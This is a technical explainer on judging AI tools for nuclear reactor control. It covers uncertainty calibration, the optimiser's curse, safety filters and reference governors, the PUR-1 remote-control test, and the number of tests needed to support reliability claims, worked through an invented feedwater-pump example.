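No single method gives the best uncertainty estimates on every problem. In *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025), the exact Gaussian process gave the best estimates of five methods and the deep ensemble came second, but the Gaussian process did poorly on Wu and colleagues' artificial data. A plant should probably start with a deep ensemble, use conformal prediction to correct the width of its intervals, and then judge the result by its coverage on held-out plant events, because the choice of method is only weak evidence of how reliable the intervals will be.

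### Why errors grow along a forecast

Many models forecast one step ahead, then use that forecast as the input for the next step. If eₜ is the error after t minutes, a simple description of what happens is:

**eₜ₊₁ = a × eₜ + new error**

Suppose each minute adds a new random error with a standard deviation of 0.95 points. If old errors persist unchanged (a = 1), the standard deviation after 10 minutes is 0.95 × √10, or 3 points. If each step enlarges the existing error by a tenth (a = 1.1), it is 5 points. A controller that pulls the level back to its target can bring a below 1, and the error then levels off. Bias is worse than random error because it does not cancel, so with a = 1, a model that is 0.3 points too optimistic every minute is 3 points too optimistic after 10 minutes.

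Training can hide this growth. Developers often train a model on true past readings, but in a long forecast it has to work from its own earlier outputs, including their errors. The severe-accident model received its own outputs during training, and errors still built up over the forecast. Its test was also easier than real use because the model was given the actual times at which pumps stopped and operators acted, which nobody knows in advance during a real accident.

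The uncertainty estimate has to account for the errors carried through every step of the forecast, so an interval calculated for one minute ahead can't be used for ten minutes ahead. *GeoQ* (2026) describes how its researchers tracked these errors for two of the methods they compared. With an ensemble, they ran each network separately through the whole forecast and compared the results at the end. With a Gaussian process, they drew random samples at each step and fed them into the next one.

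### Checking calibration

The basic check is to count how many held-out events fall inside their predicted intervals. With 100 events and a true coverage of 95%, one to nine misses would be normal, so a small test can reveal only large faults. Engineers should count misses on each side separately, because a miss can trip the reactor only when the level is far below the forecast. They should also check the 99% bound if the decision depends on it, because a model can be right about its 95% intervals and still be wrong about rarer errors.

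Good overall coverage can hide poor coverage in one plant state. Suppose the developers of the feedwater tool have added half-power and slow faults to its data, and now test its 95% intervals on 200 held-out events. These figures are invented:

| Plant state | Events | Level inside the interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden pump stop, full power | 160 | 157 | 98% |
| Sudden pump stop, half power | 30 | 27 | 90% |
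| Slow loss of flow | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| All events | 200 | 190 | 95% |

Overall coverage is exactly on target, but the intervals fail in four of the ten slow faults. In practice the gap is often smaller but still matters. When Lawal and colleagues shifted the test data moderately, most methods covered 5 to 10 percentage points less in their worst subgroup than on average. Ten events are too few to estimate coverage for slow faults precisely, but four misses are enough reason to withhold the tool's intervals during such faults until the developers have more data.

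Engineers also need to repeat the count at different forecast horizons, such as one, five and ten minutes. If coverage falls from 96% at one minute to 80% at ten, the intervals are not widening fast enough. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty-Aware Virtual Sensing via Conformalized Neural Operators* (2025) calculates a separate conformal correction for each location where its model makes a prediction, and a plant could do the same for each minute of a forecast.

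A crew deciding whether the reactor will trip cares about the whole ten minutes. If each minute had its own 95% interval and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one miss in ten minutes would be 40%. Errors in neighbouring minutes are usually correlated, so the real figure would be lower but still above 5%. Calibrating directly on the lowest level in each event is simpler. The engineers subtract the actual lowest level from the forecast one, which gives a single error per event for the quantity that decides whether the reactor trips.

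### From the forecast margin to the chance of a trip

If these errors follow a normal distribution and average zero, the chance that the true level falls below 20% is:

**P = Φ((20 − forecast) ÷ σ)**

Φ is the normal curve's cumulative probability, which any spreadsheet can calculate. For a forecast of 27% and a standard deviation σ of 3 points, the trip limit is 2.33 standard deviations below the forecast, and P is about 1%. If σ is really 4 points, the limit is 1.75 standard deviations below the forecast, and P is about 4%.

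| Forecast lowest level | Chance of a level below 20%, σ = 3 | Chance of a level below 20%, σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.8% | 10.6% |
| 27% | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| 29% | 0.1% | 1.2% |

In the invented plant, the tool may fail on one demand in 100. If every forecast had this margin, a σ of 3 would use the whole allowance, leaving none for missing or late outputs. A σ of 4 would raise the accident frequency to 4 in 10 million a year, four times the ceiling.

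Engineers need many events to tell these two values apart. If they measure a standard deviation of 3 points from 20 independent events, the true value could reasonably be anywhere from 2.3 to 4.4. Cautious engineers would use a figure near the top of that range until they had more data.

The assumption of a normal distribution matters most when the margin is large. Suppose 95% of forecasts have a standard deviation of 2 points and the other 5%, perhaps those made with a faulty gauge, have a standard deviation of 10.2 points. The overall standard deviation is still 3 points. At a forecast of 27%, the chance of a trip is 1.3%, compared with 1.0% under a normal distribution. At a forecast of 32%, the chance is 0.6%, about 200 times the 0.003% under a normal distribution. Extra margin protects against ordinary errors far better than against the occasional very bad forecast.

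The crew should not have to do any of this during a fault. The plant can work out in advance the lowest forecast it will accept. For a 1% chance of a trip, this is 27% if σ is 3 and 29.3% if σ is 4. With the larger σ, the crew would reject the proposal and use the fallback. The tool could instead search for another power cut with a forecast above 29.3%, but a search through many forecasts tends to favour ones that are too high, so the error bounds would no longer hold.

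## Checking an optimisation before acting on it

The error bounds worked out so far apply to a plan that someone chose before seeing its forecast. An optimiser picks a plan because its forecast looks good, so that forecast is less reliable, even if the model is accurate and its intervals are well calibrated.

### Why the chosen plan looks better than it is

Suppose the feedwater tool compares 20 ways of reducing power, and the steam generator's water level would actually fall to the same minimum under all of them. Each forecast of that minimum has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The tool picks the plan with the highest forecast. Because the plans are equally good, this is the plan whose forecast errs most on the optimistic side.

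For a single plan, the chance that the true level is more than 7 points below the forecast is about 1%. For the best-looking of n plans, it is:

**P = 1 − Φ(7 ÷ 3)ⁿ**

Φ(7 ÷ 3) is 0.9902, and its 20th power is 0.82, so P is about 18%. If all 20 plans would actually take the level just below 20% and trip the reactor, a rule that accepts any plan with a forecast of 27% or more would wrongly accept a single plan about 1% of the time, but the best-looking of the 20 about 18% of the time.

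| Plans compared | Average overestimate for the chosen plan | Chance of an overestimate above 7 points | Margin needed to bring that chance back to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 1% | 7.0 points |
| 5 | 3.5 points | 5% | 8.6 points |
| 20 | 5.6 points | 18% | 9.9 points |
| 100 | 7.5 points | 63% | 11.2 points |
| 1,000 | 9.7 points | over 99% | 12.8 points |

Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. A faster computer makes it worse, because it can compare more plans before the deadline.

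Assuming independent errors is pessimistic, because all 20 forecasts start from the same gauges. A gauge that reads too high raises them all together and doesn't change which plan ranks first. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the chance of an overestimate above 7 points falls from 18% to about 5%. The effect also shrinks when the plans differ greatly, since a much better plan will usually rank first despite the errors. It is strongest among plans of nearly equal merit, where an optimiser that keeps refining its answer does most of its searching.

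A trained model repeats the same error on the same input, so a wide enough search will find the plans about which the model is most over-optimistic. Many of these will be in conditions for which it had little training data. Engineers can reduce the problem by limiting the search to plans inside the tool's operating envelope.

### Why the best score is often near a limit

A tool scored on electricity sales will choose the smallest power cut that the rules allow. If the only rule is that the forecast level must not drop below 20%, the tool will choose a plan in which it drops to exactly 20%. If forecast errors are equally likely in either direction, the actual level would fall below 20% in half of these plans and trip the reactor.

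*GURU* (2026) describes a simulated 100-kilowatt reactor with a controller of this kind. The controller evaluates thousands of candidate futures in parallel, and one of its settings maximises power while keeping the fuel temperature under a cap. When the cap limits power, the best plan runs the fuel at the cap. The model represents fuel temperature with a single number, so it cannot show one part of the fuel running hotter than the rest.

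Reactor core designers have worked on similar problems for decades. Zhang and colleagues describe an early use of neural networks to choose how to reload fuel so that it produced the strongest chain reaction while the local peak in power stayed below a set value. But engineers planning a refuelling have months to recheck the chosen arrangement with a slower, better model, while a crew with a failing pump has only minutes to check a recommendation.

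### Limits that the optimiser must respect

A hard constraint rules out any plan that violates it, however well the plan scores. If the constraint applies to the command itself, such as "never cut power by more than 40 points", the software can guarantee that it is met, as long as the software works, because it can check the exact command before sending it. If the constraint applies to the result, such as "keep the level above 20%", the software can guarantee only that the forecast meets it.

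Some optimisers use soft constraints, which add a penalty for crossing a limit. Suppose the penalty is $1,000 for each point below 27%, and a smaller cut would save $5,000 of electricity while lowering the forecast by 3 points. The optimiser will cross the limit because the saving exceeds the penalty. For a safety limit, it is better for the tool to report that it found no acceptable plan, so that the crew can use the fallback.

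A chance constraint limits the probability of a bad result:

**P(L(u) ≥ 20%) ≥ 1 − ε**

Here u is a plan, L(u) is the lowest level that the steam generator would reach under it, and ε is the accepted chance of going lower. If errors are normal, with a forecast m(u) and a standard deviation σ(u), this becomes:

**m(u) − z × σ(u) ≥ 20%**

For ε = 1%, z is 2.33, so the minimum forecast is 27% when the standard deviation is 3 points and 29.3% when it is 4, as found earlier. A forecast of 28% with a standard deviation of 4 points therefore fails, even though a forecast of 27.5% with a standard deviation of 3 points passes.

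If σ is right and the errors are normal, this guarantees the stated probability for each plan separately, but not for the plan that wins the comparison. One correction is to divide ε by the number of plans. With 20 plans, each must have no more than a 0.05% chance of going below 20%, which raises the lowest acceptable forecast from 27% to 29.9%. The correction holds even if the errors are correlated, though it is then stricter than necessary. It also relies on the far tail of the error distribution, where engineers have the least data. Errors in σ can now also affect which plan is chosen, since a plan whose σ is too small passes more easily.

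Many optimisers adjust their plans continuously, so there is no definite number of candidate plans to divide by. Engineers can instead run the whole optimiser on held-out faults in a simulator, carry out each plan it chooses, and record how far the result falls below the forecast. Bounds calculated from those errors already include the selection effect, but they remain valid only while the optimiser, its objective and the kinds of fault stay the same.

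### Checking the winner with a different model

A second model can remove the selection effect if it wasn't used to choose the plan and its errors are independent of the first model's. In the example with 20 plans, the first model overestimates the winner by 5.6 points on average. The second model's errors didn't affect which plan won, so its forecast for that plan is right on average, and a 7-point margin again means about a 1% chance of a trip.

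Checking a plan with a second model works when only one plan is checked. If the best plan fails and the tool keeps submitting the next-best until one passes, the process favours plans that benefit from the second model's errors as well as the first's. The plant should limit the number of attempts and increase the margin to account for repeated checks.

Independence between the two models' errors is the harder condition to meet. Two neural networks trained on the same simulator will probably both miss the pump wear that the simulator leaves out. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second forecast for the winning plan is still 2.8 points too high on average. A model built from physical equations is a better check on a trained model, although it may also assume that the pump is unworn.

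Detailed physics models are usually too slow to check an optimisation in real time. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a digital twin of Purdue University's research reactor, a computer model kept up to date with live readings from the reactor. Its detailed simulations typically take 2 hours for the neutrons and 8.6 hours for heat and flow, even on a computing cluster. For a ten-minute decision, the practical choice would be a simplified physics model that engineers have already compared with the detailed one, especially near the trip point.

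### Smaller moves and filters on commands

The tool can also act in stages. In model predictive control, software plans a sequence of moves, carries out only the first, then takes new readings and plans again. Capping the size and speed of each move limits how far a bad plan can take the plant before the next reading. For example, if power may change by no more than 3 percentage points a minute and readings are a minute apart, a bad plan can change power by at most 3 points before the next reading.

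The guarantee applies to the command, and it protects the plant only if the plant can recover from any single move. It also depends on having time to move slowly. If the weakened pump requires a power reduction of 40 points, a limit of 3 points a minute stretches the reduction to more than 13 minutes, and the crew has 10. The initial dip in level after a correct power reduction could also cause the software to reverse it.

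A reference governor is a filter that sits between whoever requests a change and the controller that makes it. If the present power target is v and the AI requests r, the governor sends the controller:

**v + κ(r − v)**

The governor sets κ, the fraction of the requested change it allows, to the largest value between 0 and 1 for which its model predicts that the plant will stay within limits. If the AI requests a drop from 100% to 60% power and the governor calculates that only half of that drop is safe for now, κ is 0.5 and the new target is 80%. The governor repeats the calculation a few seconds later.

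The guarantee comes from the option κ = 0, which keeps the present target. If the plant starts in a state where it can stay at that target safely, the governor always has at least one safe choice. The guarantee also requires correct readings, a model whose errors stay within a known bound, and disturbances no larger than the designers assumed. In the feedwater case, the guarantee fails at the start because the level is already falling and keeping power at 100% leads to a trip.

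A safety filter can deal with this by using a backup action in place of standing still. It accepts the AI's command only if the plant could still carry out the backup afterwards and remain within its limits. Otherwise it looks for the closest command that meets this condition:

**minimise (u − u_AI)², subject to the next state being in S**

Here u_AI is the AI's command, u is the command the filter sends, and S is the set of states from which the backup works. For the feedwater tool, the backup could be the plant's fallback power cut. Engineers have to establish S for every disturbance they want to cover. If they assumed only one weak pump, the guarantee no longer applies when a second pump fails.

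Neither filter ensures that a plan is good, because each checks only the limits that engineers gave it. A filter can also hide a bad optimiser during tests. If the AI proposes an unsafe command in 5% of trials and the filter catches them all, the tests will show no violations. Developers should therefore publish the rate of unsafe proposals as well as the rate of violations. The filter also needs its own evidence that it works, and it can't replace an independent protection system because it may share the AI's sensors.

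### Experiments on reactor control

Most of the published work uses simulated reactors, and much of it concerns microreactors, which are small enough to build in a factory. Many of these designs control power by rotating drums that sit around the core and have neutron-absorbing material on one side.

The University of Michigan's *nuclear microreactor controller offers autonomous load following* (2025) reports a predictive controller that works without AI. When the researchers used it to raise or lower power by 20% a minute, it kept power within 0.234% of the target. They linked the controller's model to a detailed reactor physics simulation, so the result has the limits of any simulation. It is also weak evidence about constraint violations, because a controller can follow a power target closely while running near a temperature limit. It does give developers of AI controllers a demanding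 comparison, given the regulators' preference for simple technology.

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high score, called the reward. In *Multistep Criticality Search and Power Shaping in Microreactors with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), two reinforcement learning algorithms learned to set six drums so that the chain reaction sustained itself and power was balanced between the six sectors of the core. They learned this in less than an hour with a simple reward, though balancing the power was harder than sustaining the reaction.

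The researchers left two constraints to later work: the maximum speed of the drums and the limit on how much each degree of rotation may strengthen the chain reaction. These are the constraints a real-time controller would be most likely to break. A controller trained without them could propose a drum movement that the motors cannot make, or one that raises power too fast.

*Accelerating Full-Scale Nonlinear Model Predictive Control via Surrogate Dynamics Optimization* (2026) is closer to the feedwater case because it models a full-size pressurised water reactor. The controller sets the speed of the control rods as the plant follows changes in electricity demand. It has to allow for two neutron absorbers, boron dissolved in the coolant and xenon that builds up in the fuel. The model treats demand as known because the grid operator sends the schedule in advance. The controller would have no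 such notice of a pump failure, so good performance on this task would not establish that it can handle a fault.

Slides by Chatzidakis (2026) for a US microreactor programme describe a procedure, developed at Purdue, that resembles the example with 20 plans. Software first identifies what the reactor is doing, and fixed rules narrow the possible actions. A neural network forecasts the effect of each remaining action, and another program scores the forecasts. The procedure rejects any action that exceeds a safety constraint and selects the highest-scoring action that remains. Rejecting these actions is safer than only lowering their scores, but the procedure checks the constraint against forecasts, so anyone who adopts it still has to allow for the number of actions compared.

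### The Purdue remote-control test

The most important test so far on real equipment took place at Purdue's reactor, PUR-1. In *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*, Patel (2026) reported on 23 September that Purdue engineers had adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, for the first time in the United States. This is probably the test that Idaho National Laboratory, one of Purdue's partners, announced on 13 July in *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026). The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign also took part.

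The test linked computers in Idaho, the reactor in Indiana and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia. The team in Idaho calculated movements for an auxiliary control rod and sent them to the reactor, where the rod moved without anyone on site operating it by hand. The team aimed to reduce small fluctuations in power. The reactor's own safety controls could overrule the remote system throughout the test.

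A bad command could do little harm with Purdue's equipment, according to the technical account by Theos and colleagues. The reactor's readings leave its control system through a one-way link, and the digital twin's commands go only to a separate test rig in the reactor pool. The rig moves a rod containing indium foils, which changes the chain reaction slightly. Its predictive controller works within limits on power, how fast power changes and how much the rod may strengthen the chain reaction.

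In the remote test, the team first used a digital control loop that adjusted the power automatically. It then made the loop more autonomous with a reinforcement learning model that, in Idaho National Laboratory's words, was "running in software that simulates how physical forces interact within the reactor". This could mean that the learned model controlled the real rod, or that it was trained in the simulation while something else moved the rod. Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) gives a third version, in which the learned model itself simulates the reactor. Theos and colleagues' list of the rig's control options doesn't settle the matter, because it includes reinforcement learning, predictive control and a conventional controller. It is therefore not established that a learned model controlled the real rod at any point.

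Idaho National Laboratory gives no figures for how long the test ran, how closely power followed its target or how often a command broke a limit. The test is good evidence that a remote computer can adjust a real reactor through a chain of networks, but much weaker evidence of how reliable an optimiser is. The task was easy because small corrections around a steady power involve little conflict between objectives, and a wrong move soon shows in the neutron count. PUR-1 is also tiny compared with a power reactor.

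The model of the rig is less certain at some rod positions than at others. To measure the rod's effect, the Purdue team moved it in small steps while an operator compensated with the reactor's own controls. At positions above 30 centimetres, each step changed the neutron count so little that the detector's uncertainty made up much of the result. An optimiser that treated all the measurements as equally certain could favour a position above 30 centimetres because of a measurement error.

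Feedback can also be lost when data packets go missing. The twin can replace the missing measurement with its own model's prediction, which keeps the controller running through a short gap. But until real readings return, the controller is checking its plan against a model instead of the reactor.

### A correct answer to the wrong question

Even with perfect forecasts and strict limits, an optimiser can still choose a bad plan if its objective leaves out something the plant's engineers care about. Suppose the invented plant's feedwater tool is comparing two plans for the eight hours it takes to repair the weak pump. Both keep the steam generator level well above 27%. Plan A cuts power by 15% and runs the remaining pumps above their normal rating. Plan B cuts power by 25% and runs them normally. The plant produces 1,000 megawatts of electricity, worth $50 a megawatt-hour. A second pump failure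 would trip the reactor and cost $3 million, and its probability is 2% under plan A and 0.1% under plan B.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Lost electricity | $60,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected cost of a second pump failure | $60,000 | $3,000 |
| Total | $120,000 | $103,000 |

A tool scored only on lost electricity correctly chooses plan A, but plan B is better once the objective includes pump wear. A second model would not reveal that pump wear had been left out, because it would also predict that both plans keep the level high enough.

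Comparing costs also doesn't show whether a plan is safe enough, so the optimisation should treat accident risk as a constraint. Plan A makes a trip 1.9 percentage points more likely. With one such fault a year and a protection system that fails in one of 10,000 cases, that adds 1.9 accidents per million years, which is 19 times the ceiling set for the tool. If electricity sold for five times as much, plan A would be even cheaper but just as dangerous, and the constraint would still rule it out.

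Several rod movements can bring PUR-1 to the same power. Theos and colleagues describe ranking them by different goals, such as using less fuel or limiting the build-up of substances that absorb neutrons. Even when the goals are all sensible, the choice between them can change which movement ranks best.

The length of time over which the tool scores a plan also matters. After a reactor reduces power, xenon keeps building up in the fuel for several hours, and the crew has to withdraw control rods or dilute the boron to compensate. A tool that scores only the first ten minutes may choose a plan that leaves little room to do this. Extending the forecast to cover the xenon buildup would help, but forecast errors grow with time, so it may be better to require every plan to keep some rod movement in reserve.

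Engineers can test an objective before operators use the tool in a control room. They can run the tool on past faults for which experienced operators agree on a good response, and investigate each case in which it recommends something else. They can also raise and lower the weights by, say, half. If a small change in the weight on pump wear switches the recommendation from plan A to plan B, the crew should see both plans and the trade-offs of each.

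## Testing enough to support the reliability claim

The hypothetical feedwater tool must not fail on more than one demand in 100, a limit that follows from the plant's accident ceiling. If engineers run it on 100 simulated pump faults and it handles them all, that is weak evidence that it meets the limit, because a tool that fails on one demand in 50 would also handle all 100 about 13% of the time.

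### How many tests without a failure

If a tool fails on each demand with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers usually want a tool that only just misses the target to have no more than a 5% chance of passing them all. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives:

**n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), rounded up**

For small p, this is close to 3 ÷ p. Replacing 0.05 with 0.01 gives the number of tests for 99% confidence.

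| Highest acceptable p | Tests without failure, 95% confidence | Tests without failure, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

At one demand a year, 299 real demands take 299 reactor-years. If all 94 US reactors ran the same tool in shadow operation, with nobody acting on its output, they would meet 299 demands in just over three years, though their pumps and gauges differ. The same fleet would need more than 300 years for a target of 0.0001, so most of the tests have to take place in a simulator.

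The 95% describes the test campaign, not the probability that the tool is good enough. A supplier who submits ten versions, each of which fails on one demand in 100, has a 40% chance of at least one passing all 299 tests. The plant should fix the number of tests in advance and use new faults for each version. To allow one failure, it needs 473 tests instead of 299. The supplier also needs a tool that fails much less often than the limit allows, because even one that fails once in 1,000 demands has a 26% chance of failing at least one of the 299 tests.

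### The industry's 95/95 criterion

Nuclear engineers already use this formula. To show that emergency cooling would cope with a broken pipe, they simulate the accident many times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random for each run. One requirement, described in *A More Realistic Uncertainty Analysis Approach for the LOCA Safety Criterion* (Kloos and Pointner, 2016), is that the fuel's metal cladding must stay below 1,200°C with a probability of at least 95%, at a stated level of statistical confidence. Analysts commonly set the confidence at 95% too. With p = 0.05, the formula then gives 59 runs. If all 59 stay below the limit, the analysts can be 95% confident that at least 95% of all such runs would.

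The method goes back to a theorem by the statistician Samuel Wilks, and the number of runs it needs does not depend on how many inputs are uncertain. *Non-Parametric Order Statistics* explains why this suited the industry. One alternative, fitting a simpler model to the simulation's results, took more runs as the number of inputs grew. Another, sampling at random until the whole distribution was clear, took too many runs of a slow program.

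Even if all 59 runs pass, one run in 20 could still exceed the limit. That can be tolerable for a large pipe break, which is very rare. But the feedwater tool faces a demand every year, and 59 clean tests would support only p = 0.05, five times its allowance. The 59 runs also can't show that the simulation is right, because if its physics is wrong, all 59 temperatures may be wrong in the same direction.

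### What makes a simulated test count

The formula assumes that the tests are independent and arise in the same proportions as real demands, that the model stays the same throughout, and that whoever judges the results recognises every failure. Simulator campaigns can break all of these assumptions.

Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2017) show in *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach* how much work a good test campaign takes. For the NRC, they tested a digital system that shuts down the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho when something goes wrong in one of its experimental cooling loops. The system used conventional software with no AI. The plant's risk assessment lists combinations of equipment failures and how often each is expected to occur. From the 200 most important combinations, they drew 10,000 cases in proportion to their frequency. They also varied details such as how long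 a valve took to close, from 15 to 45 seconds. A physics program turned each case into sensor signals, and a test computer fed these to the real equipment.

Even so, the demands were only approximately realistic. Every case began at full power, and the researchers often assumed that all values within a range were equally likely. A feedwater campaign could be less realistic still. Suppose 30% of real faults develop slowly, as in the earlier example, but all 299 tests use sudden pump stops. The tests would support p = 0.01 only for sudden stops. The tool could still fail on every slow fault, and therefore on as many as 31% of real demands.

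The results of the Idaho tests were hard to judge, even though the system had only one task. In the first run, 27 shutdown signals came late and 964 came early. The team then removed the artificial noise it had added to the signals, calibrated the equipment better and reran all 10,000 cases under a new definition of "on time". This time 45 signals were late and 16 were early. The laboratory showed that small inaccuracies in the input and output hardware could account for all of them, and the team counted no failures. That explanation is plausible, and the new definition was stricter than the system's design requirements. But if the 45 late signals had counted as failures, the estimated failure probability would have been about 0.0046, some 46 times the goal of 0.0001.

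Chu and colleagues' main result is that 10,000 tests without a failure demonstrate a mean failure probability of 0.0001. They assumed before testing that every failure probability from 0 to 1 was equally likely, which gives a mean of 1 ÷ (n + 2) after n tests without a failure. But the 95% upper bound from the same 10,000 tests is about 0.0003. A plant that wanted 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.0001 would need nearly 30,000 tests without a failure.

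An AI proposal is harder to check than a shutdown signal because the simulator has to carry it out to show whether it works. If this check misses one failure in five at random, the plant can compensate by running 373 tests instead of 299. But more tests can't reveal failures caused by something the simulator leaves out, such as pump wear.

Independence fails when many tests are near-copies of one another. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, describe this with one extra number, λ, the chance that a failure on one test is followed by a failure on the next. The chance that all n tests pass is then:

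**(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − λ)p ÷ (1 − p))ⁿ⁻¹**

Let p be the chance that the tool fails a test, and λ the chance that it fails a test right after failing the previous one. If both are 0.01, the tests are independent, and the tool has a 5% chance of passing all 299. If λ is 0.5, that chance rises to 22%, and the plant needs 591 tests to bring it back to 5%. If λ is 1, the tool either passes every test or fails every test, so it has a 99% chance of passing them all, however many there are.

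The model must also stay unchanged, so the count of clean tests restarts each time the developers retrain it. Adelard points out that if a model keeps learning in service, the plant would have to show that every possible change in the model's behaviour is safe, and considers this infeasible in most cases. A language model that a supplier updates remotely has the same problem if the plant can't keep it on one version.

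### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Two papers from the early 1990s set out the limits of testing, mainly for systems such as aircraft controls that must fail less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider an observer who starts with no view about a program and watches it run for a time t₀ without failure. The chance that it runs for a further time t is:

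**t₀ ÷ (t + t₀)**

So after 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%. For an even chance of a billion more, the observer must already have seen a billion. An observer who wants to claim a million failure-free hours but can test for only 1,000 must have believed before testing that the system would run for roughly a million.

Finding and fixing faults is not enough to support the reliability claim. In one set of records that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total test time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures first, and the remaining faults take longer and longer to find. A supplier's good record helps only a little. If a development method has succeeded in ten projects out of ten, the same kind of reasoning gives the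 eleventh a one-in-12 chance of failing.

In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) calculate how long testers would need to run a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour missions to see a single failure. With one copy, it would take about 1.1 million years on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 114 years.

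They then argue that having separate teams write three versions of the program and taking a majority vote does not avoid the problem. If each version fails on one run in a million and the failures are independent, two fail together on about three runs in a trillion. At one run a second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, the chance of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1%. Showing by experiment that two versions rarely fail together would take as long as testing the whole system. Littlewood and Strigini add that some inputs are hard for every version, so even versions written by teams that never speak to each other tend to fail on the same inputs. The same objection applies to a vote among three neural networks.

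None of this rules out the feedwater tool's target, which is much more modest. In a later note, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. Faster computers have made much longer simulated test campaigns feasible, but the two think this shifts the doubt to whether the test equipment and whatever judges the results can be trusted, and the Idaho tests support their view.

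The argument does apply to protection systems. A report from the Finnish regulator STUK quotes a national requirement that an emergency shutdown fail on fewer than one in 100,000 demands "with a good confidence". Showing this at 95% confidence takes 299,572 tests without a failure. Sizewell B, a British pressurised water reactor, needed a failure probability of one in 10 million for its protection system as a whole. According to Salako and Zhao, the target was one in 1,000 for the software-based part and one in 10,000 for a separate hard-wired part. Meeting both targets gives one in 10 million for the whole system only if the two parts fail independently. An AI tool that needed p = 0.00001, as in the earlier case of a shared sensor fault, would also be in this range.

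### Combining tests with other evidence

One reply to Littlewood and Strigini is that engineers usually start with some view of a program, because they know how the developers built it and how similar programs have behaved. Bayesian inference combines such beliefs with test results, but it normally requires a complete probability distribution for p, which few engineers could honestly supply. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the beliefs they can defend, and takes the least favourable result from all the distributions consistent with those beliefs.

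Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give a general solution for the chance that software will handle its next m demands after k successes and r failures. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that the feedwater tool's p is at most 0.001, but has no idea how high it might be otherwise. Before any tests, the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand is about one in ten. After 299 clean tests, it is about 0.0011. This is an expected failure rate, so it can't be compared directly with the much higher figure of 0.01 that the tests support by themselves, which is a 95% bound.

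Most of the improvement comes from the engineer's belief. Without a prior belief, the worst case remains certain failure, however many tests the tool passes. If the tool fails one test, the worst case goes back to almost certain failure on the next demand. This is because the engineer's statement allows for a tool that has a 90% chance of being perfect and a 10% chance of failing nearly always, and a single failure rules out perfection. To get a useful answer after a failure, the engineer would have to say more, such as how likely p is to lie between 0.001 and 0.01, which is difficult to justify for a trained model.

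The method is good at exposing weak assumptions. Salako and Zhao applied it to the Sizewell target of 0.0001, for three hypothetical assessors who each allowed a 5% chance that successive test results were positively correlated. As clean tests accumulated, the worst-case confidence rose, peaked and then fell towards zero. A long enough run of successes becomes suspicious because it could also mean that the tests were too easy or the judge could not recognise a failure. Under the usual assumption of independence, confidence keeps rising towards certainty. The assessors' beliefs were illustrative, and the analysis played no part in licensing the plant.

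Another option is to change the design. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a system with two channels, one complex and one so simple that it may contain no dangerous fault. The probability that both fail on a demand is at most the complex channel's failure probability multiplied by the probability that the simple one is imperfect. If the feedwater tool has a failure probability of 0.01 and engineers are 95% sure that a simple check on its proposals is perfect, that upper limit is 0.0005. Engineers don't have to measure how often the two fail together. But a perfect check must stop every harmful proposal, which is a demanding standard for a simple one.

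### Concentrating the tests on rare conditions

Random tests seldom reach rare conditions. If two pumps weaken together in 1% of feedwater faults, 299 random tests will include about three such cases, and there is a 5% chance that they will include none. Engineers can instead test the rare condition separately and weight the result:

**p = 0.99 × p(one pump) + 0.01 × p(two pumps)**

One hundred tests with two weak pumps and no AI failures support a failure probability of about 0.03 in that condition. The condition makes up 1% of cases, so it adds 0.0003 to p. Random sampling would need about 10,000 tests to include 100 such cases. The smaller number of tests is enough only if the 1% figure is right, and that share can rise as pumps age. A plant's risk assessment can supply the weights, as one did in Idaho, but it may not list the conditions that cause AI errors, such as a drifting gauge during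 a pump fault.

Engineers can also use software to search for failures by changing a simulated fault step by step to make the tool perform as badly as possible. Researchers used a search like this on ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and found simulated encounters that ended in near misses. This method finds faults efficiently, but it does not measure p, because it can miss failures and does not show how often the ones it finds would occur.

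Littlewood and Strigini were sceptical of stress tests for software in general. A bridge that holds twice its normal load will almost certainly hold the normal load, but software has no equivalent of load. A feedwater tool that copes with a very fast loss of flow may still fail on a slower one. Their objection is fair when engineers test only extreme cases and assume that less extreme ones are safe, but it has less force when they test every condition and weight the results.

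### Proving what a network cannot do

Formal verification proves a claim about every input in a stated range instead of testing examples. The simplest method calculates upper and lower bounds on each neuron's output, one layer at a time. For example, a neuron's output might be 2a − b, or zero if that is negative. If a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, the output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this for every neuron gives bounds on the network's final output. These bounds are valid but often much too wide, because the method ignores that some neurons rise and fall together. Exact methods avoid this by splitting the problem into many cases, but the number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

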